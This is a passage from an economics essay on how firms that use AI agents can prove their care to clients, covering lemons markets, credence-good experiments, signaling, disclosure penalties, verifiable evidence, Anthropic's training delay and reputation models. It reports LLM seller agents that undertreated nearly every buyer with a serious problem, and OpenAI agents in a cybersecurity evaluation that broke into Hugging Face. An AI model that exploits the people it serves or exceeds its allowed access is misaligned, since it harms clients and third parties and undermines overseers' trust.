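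Better agents would also raise the right limit. If they made half as many mistakes, it would rise from $4,400 to $8,900, just as it would if visibility fell from 1 to 0.5. An outsider can't tell from the limit alone whether agents have improved or care has become less visible.

### Buyers with incomplete information

The threshold also assumes that buyers use what they can see. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* They gave 330 people 30 decisions each about whether images of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15 percent of the time. The researchers expected people working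 alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every system with a low score was a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

| Lemons among ten systems | High-scoring systems that were good | Extra coins per ten decisions with scores shown |
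|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The scores helped people get about one more answer in ten right when lemons were few or moderately common. Participants who could see the scores did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems. When nine systems were lemons, participants who chose one with a high score still had a three in four chance of getting a lemon. The sensible response was to answer alone, but many people kept delegating. An incomplete label may be least useful in the markets that have deteriorated most.

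People without scores found out after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved. They overestimated it when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Alder's and Birch's clients get much less feedback than this.

Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons but had full information, so they could be certain which system was the good one. They almost always avoided the lemons but delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for other reasons. Full visibility might therefore help a careful firm win clients from careless rivals without persuading everyone else to become a client.

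The experiment tests only the half of the argument that is about buyers. Prices were fixed and nobody played a seller, so no seller could cut quality or leave. Erlei and colleagues say their model would predict that if prices could move, they would fall as lemons spread, until good sellers withdrew and left an even larger share of lemons.

### Sellers in a laboratory market

Sellers did have choices in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which 936 students traded a credence good over 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a serious problem and did not know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6. In a trade, the seller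 learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices.

The researchers varied four conditions. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the treatment actually given. With competition, buyers could compare four sellers' prices. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. The table shows some of the 16 combinations. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that got the cheap treatment, and efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that people achieved.

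| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Average price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 7.08 | 0.18 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 7.14 | 0.27 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 6.44 | 0.16 |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 7.77 | 0.84 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 0.13 |
| Competition and verifiability | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 0.34 |
| Competition and liability | 99% | Impossible | 5.42 | 0.92 |

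Liability made by far the largest difference. Sellers still overcharged in three quarters of the cases where they could, but buyers knew their problems would be solved, so most of them traded. The software enforced liability perfectly and at no cost, whereas a real client would have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and perhaps go to court. The result is therefore evidence that sellers respond when they bear the cost of failure, but weaker evidence that any particular law would work as well.

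Verifiability alone made almost no difference, although theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. The prediction assumed sellers would set prices that earned them the same profit from either treatment, which would remove the temptation to choose the wrong one. Only about 4 percent of price offers did this, and about 95 percent made the cheap treatment more profitable. Buyers could verify which treatment they got, but they couldn't tell in advance whether it would be enough. Similarly, someone reading a log of a bookkeeper's approvals can see what was approved, but not whether the checking was enough.

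This is not direct evidence against the visibility threshold, because the threshold concerns what buyers learn before they pay, and buyers in the experiment had to commit before the seller chose a treatment. But it does suggest that care should count as visible only when buyers can tell whether it is sufficient, not just that some step occurred.

Competition alone lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but it did not raise efficiency. Undertreatment was higher than in the market without competition, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sellers competed on price because buyers could compare prices but not honesty. Adding competition significantly raised efficiency only when there was verifiability and no liability. This gives some support to the general claim, since competition seems to have helped more when buyers could see something about what they were getting. With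 liability, efficiency was already high, so competition had less room to improve it.

The experiment also offers some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. In the market with no rules, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although the cheap treatment would have earned them more. Some firms will presumably also keep up their checks when skipping them would earn more. But these sellers were students in a session of about an hour and a half, and low earnings could not put them out of business, whereas an honest firm with higher costs than its rivals has to survive for years.

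### When language models buy and sell

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same kind of market, with a single round, but human sellers could let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, choose their prices and treatments. In one version, sellers could also choose the model's goal, such as maximizing the seller's profit, maximizing the combined gains of both sides, or fairness. All buyers saw the prices and which sellers had delegated, and some could also see the goals.

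When the goals were hidden and there was no liability or verifiability, 53 percent of buyers chose a model whose goal was the seller's profit, probably because it set lower prices. When the goals were visible, only 11 percent did. The share that chose a model whose goal was to maximize combined gains rose from 20 to 58 percent, and efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the claim about visibility.

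The sellers did not know that buyers might see the goals they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows that visibility can change which sellers buyers reward, but it does not show how sellers would respond to being watched. Buyers also received the information free and could rely on it, which is rarely true of a firm's description of its own agents. Sellers also had a reason to keep buyers uninformed. Without other rules, they earned most, 1.9 each on average, when every model pursued the seller's profit and buyers could not see this. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the models' goals and buyers saw those goals.

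People were also warier of AI sellers when they had no protection. Without rules, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, while 44 to 50 percent approached a language model seller. With liability, about 78 percent approached each kind. If clients can see that a firm uses agents but not how carefully, careful and careless firms alike may lose some clients.

Clients may eventually let their own agents choose a bookkeeping firm. In Erlei's simulations with language models on both sides, the agents traded only when there was liability, and then all of them did. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 trade for 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices, and most buyers came to trade. But sellers with no particular goal, or with instructions to maximize their own profit, undertreated almost every buyer with a serious problem.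 In the comparable market with human students, the undertreatment rate was 73 percent.

The buying agents paid attention mostly to how low prices were, not to what the prices implied about the sellers' incentives. Sellers with any customers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 among the students. Verifiability did not fix these markets. For sellers with no particular goal and no reputation to protect, efficiency was 0.47 without verifiability and 0.09 with it.

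Instructing sellers to maximize combined gains reduced undertreatment to about 6 percent in the market without verifiability or reputation, but these sellers set prices so low that they lost money on average. Sellers instructed to be fair undertreated even less often and roughly broke even. A real firm could not keep losing money, so a well-intentioned one would have to charge enough to cover its costs.

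These results come from one model with particular instructions, and newer models may account for sellers' incentives better. Buying agents could also make a firm's care more visible, since they could read contracts and logs that a small client would never open. But if an agent collects this information and then picks the cheapest firm, Alder has no more reason to keep its bookkeeper than if the client could not see the checks.

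## Voluntary disclosure and costly signals

Alder can announce on its website that a bookkeeper reviews every large payment, rather than wait for clients to discover that it is careful. But Birch could publish the same sentence without hiring anyone, so clients couldn't use the announcement to tell the two firms apart. To show that it is more careful, Alder has to do something that Birch would not find worth copying.

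### When a signal separates firms

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such an act is convincing, using education as his main example. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 but the more productive workers, who find studying easier, only one half. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

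Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers would spend *y* on it, so they don't get it if *y* is more than 1. More productive workers would spend *y*/2, so they get it if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement with *y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

The same condition applies to firms. The reward for looking careful must be greater than the signal's cost to a careful firm and smaller than its cost to a careless one. Sponsoring a local football team may be expensive, but it costs Alder and Birch the same, so it shows only that a firm can afford it.

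Workers in Spence's model can't change how productive they are, but Birch could become more careful by hiring a bookkeeper. When firms can choose how careful to be, the signal also has to make care worth paying for. If checks cost 20 a job, as in the earlier example, the signal must cost a careless firm at least 20 more than it costs a careful one. Otherwise, a firm would earn more by skipping the checks and buying the signal.

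### What a user firm can offer

A published oversight policy does not by itself show that a firm is careful, because any firm can copy one in an afternoon. Public registries of agents have the same weakness. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* describes a contract review in which the agent that got the summary wrong had advertised skill in exactly that task.

A policy is more informative if lying about it is expensive. At $2 a review, Birch saves $960 a year by skipping human review for a client with 480 important payments. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone exposes a false claim of human review, the penalty would have to exceed $19,200 per client to make the lie unprofitable. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers who report false claims about how safely organizations develop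 or use AI. Birch's staff could report such a claim because they would know that nobody reviewed the payments. If a bounty raised the chance of exposure to 25 percent, any penalty above $3,840 would be enough.

A careless firm that opens its logs must either reveal the missing approvals or fake them, and faking them is cheap. Reviewing 480 payments properly takes 24 hours a year, but clicking "approve" after two seconds on each takes 16 minutes and costs about $11. A client who studied the timing might notice, but Birch could program a delay. Logs can also expose trade secrets or other people's private information, which is part of why Brundage considers credible signals hard to produce.

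The right to audit is a good signal of care only if the client might use it, because otherwise a careless firm loses nothing by offering it. Birch would hesitate to offer it to a large company with its own auditors, but could safely offer it to a small client who would never exercise it.

Alder could also refuse some tasks, for example by never letting its agent pay a new account until the client has confirmed the details by phone. Clients can see this, and refusing work costs Birch somewhat more than Alder, since Birch earns more on each payment it doesn't review. But clients learn little from the refusal about how carefully a firm handles the payments it does accept.

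A guarantee comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose the important payments average $10,000, a bad payment loses the whole amount, and the firm promises to refund it. The table gives the guarantee's yearly cost per client.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $960 | $0 |
| Expected refunds | $240 | $2,400 |
| Total with the guarantee | $1,200 | $2,400 |

The guarantee turns Birch's cost advantage over Alder into a disadvantage, and Birch would then save money by hiring a bookkeeper. The client doesn't need to know which firm is careful, because the careless one pays for its own mistakes.

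The refund promise works only if clients notice bad payments and can make the firm pay. If fewer than about 44 percent of bad payments led to a refund, Birch would again be cheaper. The firm must also be able to afford the refunds. A single faulty instruction that misdirected one payment for each of 200 clients would cost $2 million, and a firm that would go bankrupt long before paying that much risks far less than that by making the promise.

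### Why silence should give careless firms away

Firms would not need costly signals if they could prove how careful they are. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that competition might then lead firms to disclose nearly everything. Economists call this argument unraveling.

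Suppose equal numbers of firms take high, medium and low care, and buyers value their work at 100, 60 and 45 a job. Each firm can prove its level of care for free or say nothing. Buyers pay a silent firm the average value of all the silent firms' work.

| Step | Firms still silent | Price a silent firm gets | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, middle and low | 68.33 | High, which would get 100 |
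| 2 | Middle and low | 52.50 | Middle, which would get 60 |
| 3 | Low | 45 | Nobody |

At first, the middle firms prefer to stay silent because the high firms raise the average among silent firms. Once the high firms have disclosed, silence costs the middle firms 7.50 a job, so they disclose too. Buyers then know that any firm still silent has a low level of care. This happens without a law requiring disclosure, and the low firms gain nothing by staying silent.

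The argument assumes that firms can hide the truth but can't fake it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses the term one-sided verification for a similar situation, in which an AI agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The assumption often doesn't hold for care, because a careless firm can easily fake an approval.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

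Proof usually costs money, and this can stop disclosure partway. If proving a level of care cost 25 a job, the high firms would still disclose, because they would keep 75 after paying for the proof. The middle firms would keep only 35, less than the 45 they would get by staying silent even if buyers assumed the worst, so they would not disclose. Buyers could then no longer tell middle firms from low ones, and both would sell at 52.50, which is 7.50 more than the low firms' work was worth.

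The cost is easiest to justify when a lot is at stake. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes hypothetical software agents that buy verified facts about products in stages. An agent shopping for a used car might read the free listing first, then pay £20 toward an independent report on the car's condition. An expensive report would not be worth buying for a spare part that costs £15 to £35. Proof may also cost more than it is worth for a small client of Alder's.

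If buyers can't verify the claims at all, every firm will claim the highest level of care. The claims then carry no information, and all the firms sell at 68.33.

Unraveling also fails if buyers don't treat silence as bad news. Suppose some trusting buyers assume that a silent firm is average and pay it 68.33, while the rest assume the worst and pay 45. If more than about 64 percent of buyers are trusting, a middle firm earns more by saying nothing, even when proof is free. Low firms earn more by staying silent if any buyers are trusting.

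In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how people interpret silence. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, so silence should mean 1.

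Senders revealed high numbers but often hid lower ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would guess, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. Receivers did better with repeated feedback, which bookkeeping clients rarely get. Receivers also knew that the sender had seen a number, whereas a real firm may be silent because it doesn't know how well people supervise its agents. Many of the professionals in ISACA's poll did not know this.

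Some people don't disclose their AI use because they think the other side already knows. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied freelancers through 41 interviews, two surveys of 100 workers each and a survey of 145 clients. Workers most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds of workers believed that clients could usually spot it. Clients were much less sure they could, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5, and generally preferred workers to volunteer the information. One worker treated a client's failure to mention AI as a silent "yes." Workers and clients could therefore interpret the same silence in opposite ways without anyone intending to deceive.

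### The penalty for admitting to AI

Before Alder can prove that it supervises its agents, it has to admit that it uses them, and that admission may itself reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) found, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor dropped by 16 percent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, which is the closest of these cases to Alder's.

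Schilke and Reimann explain in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that trust fell most steeply when someone else exposed the AI use. A firm should therefore disclose if it is likely to be found out, but may prefer not to if it expects to keep its secret.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked for the reasons. It found that disclosure made people's work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, and a further experiment confirmed the pattern. Evidence of a diligent human reviewer might ease the concern about commitment, but it might not ease the other two. The 2025 experiments found a penalty even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading.

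Other researchers have found similar penalties in other kinds of work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that labels on advertisements reduced the share of people who clicked by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasized machine efficiency. Bookkeeping clients may care more about efficiency than about whether a person did the work, so these results could overstate the penalty Alder would face.

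Some evidence also suggests that the penalty fades as people get used to AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a message described the code's author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The seniority label affected both, so the experiment could detect bias from a label.

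Of these engineers, 97.8 percent used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, where an earlier study by Gai and colleagues found that disclosing AI help lowered ratings of competence by 9 percent. Only 41 percent of the engineers there had adopted AI, and the penalty came entirely from those who had not adopted it. The Microsoft results rule out a penalty that large, provided the engineers noticed the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they noticed it, although written feedback mentioned AI more often when the label mentioned it.

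Readers may also value a mix of human and machine work. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine-learning expertise rated summaries of research papers. They preferred summaries written by a person and edited by a language model, followed by those written by a person alone and then those written by the model alone. This is mildly encouraging for a firm that combines agents with human review, although in this study the model edited the person's work rather than the reverse.

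The evidence for a penalty is fairly strong among people who are not used to AI and weak among those who use it every day. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the experiments it reviewed used American, Dutch and British samples. In advertising, those experiments found both positive and negative effects. Most studies also measure how people react to AI use in general, rather than how clients would compare a careful user of agents with a careless one.

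Still, even a modest penalty could keep a careful firm quiet. Suppose that admitting to agents costs Alder 10 a job, and that each client whom it convinces of its care will pay 30 more. Alder gains from disclosure only if its proof convinces more than a third of clients. Staying silent also carries a risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes its agents, and exposure would cost 25 a job, the expected loss is 2.50. Alder should then disclose if it can convince more than a quarter of clients. In general, disclosure pays when

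*pg* + *eL* > *t*

where *p* is the share of clients whom the proof convinces, *g* is what each of them adds, *e* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the loss from it and *t* is the cost of admitting to agents.

Careful and careless firms may therefore both stay silent, for different reasons. If many careful firms are silent, clients can't treat silence as proof of carelessness, so unraveling can fail even if clients are perfectly rational.

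The penalty is probably worst for the first firm to disclose. If Alder admits to using agents and Birch uses them without saying so, clients may compare Alder's agent with a person they wrongly assume does the work at Birch. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested a similar case, in which one author reports that AI agents helped with the research and competing authors report no AI use. It warns that reviewers who penalize such a report, whether people or AI systems, give authors a reason to understate the AI's role. Once clients assume that every bookkeeping firm uses agents, whether from experience or because a law requires all firms to say so, Alder loses little by admitting it and can compete on how well it supervises its agents.

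### Evidence that software can check

Software can make some claims about agents much harder to fake. A digital signature can show who authorized an action, and an attestation can show that a particular program ran on particular inputs. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes four things that such evidence can cover. The table applies them to Alder.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
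|---|---|---|
| Signed authorization | The client allowed the agent to make payments up to a stated limit | Whether the limit was sensible |
| Record of inputs | The agent used only the permitted kinds of data | Whether the data were correct |
| Execution record or attestation | The software held every payment above $10,000 for approval | Whether the bookkeeper read the invoice before approving it |
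| Record of the outcome | A later refund or complaint belongs to a particular payment | Whether a good result came from care or luck |

These kinds of evidence complement one another. If a claim depends on the authorization, the inputs and the execution, Xie multiplies their coverage as a benchmark, so evidence that covers 90 percent of each covers only about 73 percent of the whole claim. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, separates some of these steps by keeping signed records of what the buyer wanted and what was in the cart apart from the payment. Such records can show that a purchase was authorized, but not that it was a good idea.

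Xie's model shows why the choice of evidence matters. A seller and a buyer each have an agent price a deal. Suppose both want the buyer to keep 20 percent of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay no more than 72. The agents don't trade, although both followed the same rule.

The two sides disagree about the value, so proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule would not help. Evidence for the seller's estimate might help if it persuaded the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate. If the buyer instead accepted the estimate but suspected that the seller had broken its pricing rule, proof that the seller had followed it would help. In the model, verification restores trade only if it covers the point in dispute.

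Evidence of care also needs to address what the outsider doubts. If a bank worries that Birch's agent might exceed its payment limit, an attestation that the software enforces the limit could be enough. But a thousand valid signatures would not reassure a client who doubts that Alder's bookkeeper pays attention. Planting a few bad invoices would be more informative, because it would test whether the bookkeeper notices them.

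Good evidence can also lead people to give agents more freedom. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who can't verify the seller's restraint sets a strict price limit, and the seller's agent charges whatever earns the most. With attestation, the seller holds its prices down and the buyer relaxes the limit. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10, so it would adopt attestation at any cost below about 0.24. The norm for how much autonomy agents get could rise in the same way, as partners let agents do more because they can verify the remaining limits.

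Firms may still provide too little evidence. Xie points out that a seller weighs its own gain against the cost of verification and ignores what buyers save by not inspecting. Sellers can also provide too much, for instance when the evidence mainly helps them justify higher prices. Xie's model is about personalized prices and uses no data, so it can't show how often either happens.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

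AI developers have the same difficulty proving that they are careful, and Anthropic recently tried a costlier signal than a published policy. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that over 100 staff were moving to safety work.

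In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the laws he proposes. By Spence's standard, the six-week delay is a useful signal only if a less careful developer would lose more from it. In one respect it would, because a careful developer would get security improvements it wanted anyway, while a careless one would get only good publicity for the same six weeks. But a developer that wasn't ready to start training could announce a delay without losing any time. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's original schedule, so they mostly have to take its word for what it gave up.

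The effect on dangerous capabilities may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed the training run but did not stop its research. The estimate does not count any benefit from better security or alignment.

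The delay could be a strong signal even if its effect is small. In Spence's example, education can reveal which workers are productive even if it teaches them nothing, because it is harder for less productive workers to get. Similarly, the delay might cost Anthropic a lot of revenue while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. But if Anthropic's research continues almost as before, the commercial cost may also be smaller than "six weeks" suggests. The estimate is therefore better evidence of the delay's effect than of Anthropic's sincerity.

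Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This commitment could matter more than the longer delay because it applies to every new model. It is also harder for outsiders to observe because it concerns what researchers do inside the company.

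Critics doubt either step is large enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new proposals to slowing to 85. This objection is mainly about how much safety the steps would add, so someone could accept it and still think Anthropic had shown more restraint than a careless developer would.

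Amodei expects restraint to spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can learn more about a developer than most customers can. If it works here, rivals should begin to delay their own training runs or adopt similar waits. They would have more reason to if they were sure that Anthropic had given something up. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could check whether the training run had been due to start in November and what the company did with the extra time.

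## Reputation, incidents and shared blame

Firms use signals and disclosures to convince clients before they buy. Afterwards, clients can leave a firm that turns out to be careless. If Birch hopes to keep its clients for twenty years, a reputation for skipping checks could cost it far more than a bookkeeper's wages.

### What a careless firm stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of repeat business is enough to make a firm keep its promises, without help from courts or regulators. They assumed, in customers' favor, that anyone who receives poor quality tells all the other customers at no cost, that nobody forgets, and that the firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Even then, a firm will cheat if its price only just covers the cost of good work, because it has no future profit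 to lose. It stays honest only if the steady profit from good work is worth more in total than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had noticed something similar in 1776, when he wrote that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers in other trades because people had to trust them with precious metals.

The same reasoning gives a condition for care that clients can't see when they buy. Suppose a firm does one job a year for each client and could save *s* on each job by dropping its checks. Let *π* be its profit on a careful job, *d* the chance that clients find out within the year that the checks have stopped, and *δ* the weight the firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. A careful firm can look forward to *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* and so on, which adds up to *δπ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). A firm that drops its checks for a year gains *s*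 but has a chance *d* of losing all that future profit. It does better to stay careful if

*s* ≤ *dδπ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

The same condition applies to a firm that plans to skip its checks every year until someone catches it. The table uses the earlier example, in which checks cost 20 a job, and sets *δ* at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

| Profit on a careful job (*π*) | Future profit at stake | Lowest *d* that keeps the firm careful |
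|---|---|---|
| 35 | 665 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 19 | None is high enough |

Clients in this example gain 5 from careless work, which they value at 45 and can buy for 40, so they would pay at most 95 for careful work that they value at 100. Careful work costs the firm 60, so it can earn at most 35. If clients have less than a 3 percent chance of discovering that a firm skipped checks, reputation cannot keep firms careful at any price clients would accept.

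With a profit of 10, the chance that clients find out must be at least 11 percent. Firms needed 36 percent when their only reward for care came from clients who learned about it before paying. The threshold is lower here because a firm with a reputation risks many years of profit instead of the premium on one job. But if competition cuts the profit to 2, the chance must be above 50 percent.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983, worked out how large this profit has to be. Rearranging his formula for qualities that customers sometimes fail to detect gives the condition above. He also considered delay. If customers always find out, but only after *n* years, a careful firm must earn at least *s* × (1/*δ*ⁿ − 1) on each job. With the same numbers, this minimum is about 1.1 if they find out after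 one year, 2.2 after two and 5.8 after five. So if tax errors take two years to surface instead of one, a firm needs about twice as much profit per job for it to be worth continuing to check for them.

The profit compensates a firm for what it loses while earning its reputation. In Shapiro's model, a new firm must sell good work at the price of bad work until it has a record. A careful newcomer in the example would lose 20 on its first job for each client. Shapiro also found that reputation works better with a minimum standard, because a firm then saves less by cheating. If the law enforced half of the checks, dropping the rest would save only 10. A firm with a profit of 10 would then stay careful if clients had just a 5 percent chance of finding out.

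A small firm that runs on rented software might escape its reputation by changing its name. Klein and Leffler suggest that customers can be somewhat reassured by investments that a firm would lose if it closed, such as years of brand advertising. Birch may have few such investments.

### How price competition affects reputation

The condition depends on careful work staying profitable, and competition usually lowers profits. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that competition can eliminate that profit even when customers learn the quality of every firm's past work.

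Suppose all bookkeeping firms charge 70 for careful work that costs 60, and one of them lowers its price to 65 for a year. Clients have no reason to suspect that it will skip its checks, because it still expects to earn 10 a year from each of them afterwards. If new clients tend to stay, each is worth 5 this year and 190 in later years. The firm gives up 5 on each existing client, so the discount pays if it wins more than one new client for every 39 it already has. Its rivals can do the same. The undercutting continues even after profits reach the lowest level that sustains care, and once firms can't expect to keep earning that much, their promises of care are no longer credible.

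This result depends on clients being fairly loyal. If they moved to the cheapest firm every year, a discount would attract clients who soon left, and the firm would be tempted to cheat them before they did. Clients would then have reason to distrust discounts, and firms would gain less by offering them. Earlier models reached more hopeful conclusions partly because they left out competition through discounts. In Shapiro's model, customers refuse to trust a new firm that charges too little, and he conceded that this distrust was not fully rational.

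Kranton cites some evidence that lower profits go with lower quality. A 1990 study by Rose found that more profitable US airlines were safer, especially among small carriers, and a 1984 study by Kwoka found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services. The airline result is only a correlation, and bad management might cause both financial losses and more accidents.

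Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He began with a firm that has no rivals and a long record of good results. Its customers are so sure of its quality that they blame any failure on bad luck. Failures do it little harm, so it has a reason to stop trying. Rivals restore the incentive to try, because a disappointed customer can go to another firm that has not failed. A firm then has to look better than its rivals, not just good. In the outcome Hörner analyzes, customers leave after a single bad result. This keeps good firms working hard, but it eventually drives them out too, since even a careful firm is sometimes unlucky.

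The rule would be severe but effective at Alder and Birch. If every client left for good after one bad payment, Alder would lose about 2 percent of its clients a year to bad payments, and Birch 21 percent. Alder would save $960 a year per client by dropping its reviews. With *δ* at 0.95, it would still do better to keep the reviews if its profit on a carefully served client was at least about $390 a year. If clients noticed only half of the bad payments, that minimum would rise to about $610. Even with the reviews, Alder would lose about a fifth of its original clients over ten years because of bad payments that the reviews failed to prevent.

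Reputation can also work more gradually. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. Suppose Alder and Birch attract equally many new clients, a tenth of each firm's clients leave every year for unrelated reasons, and the rest leave only after a bad payment. Alder would eventually have about 2.4 times as many clients as Birch, even without word of mouth. That advantage would take years to build, and Alder would have to pay its bookkeeper in the meantime.

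Kranton and Hörner disagree mainly about how customers interpret a low price. Kranton's customers can trust a discount because the firm still has future business to protect. Hörner's customers take a discount as a sign that the firm will stop trying, and they are right, because his firms already charge the lowest price that makes effort worthwhile. His customers can also see whether other firms are keeping their clients.

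The laboratory market described earlier gives little support to Hörner's account. Sellers undertreated buyers about as often whether or not buyers could recognize them, even though a buyer with a serious problem could tell afterwards that it remained unsolved. But that market lasted only 16 rounds, so sellers had less to lose than a real firm would. Kranton's account seems more likely to fit bookkeeping, where clients see prices every month and may never see a failure. Hörner's should fit better where bad results are frequent enough for clients to notice and compare.

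### Incidents and self-driving cars

Reputation also depends on outsiders hearing about failures and blaming the right firm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders learned how the agents had worked together from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which the independent evaluator METR published in August 2026. Few mistakes by firms that use agents will attract that much scrutiny. If Birch's agent pays the wrong account, the client may first hear about it from an unpaid supplier.

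Self-driving cars are a better test of reputation because many of their failures happen in public. Companies such as Waymo run their own software in their own fleets, so it is usually clear whose system was driving. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, notes that American regulators demand more incident reports and insurance from these companies than from ordinary drivers, partly because a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than millions of motorists.

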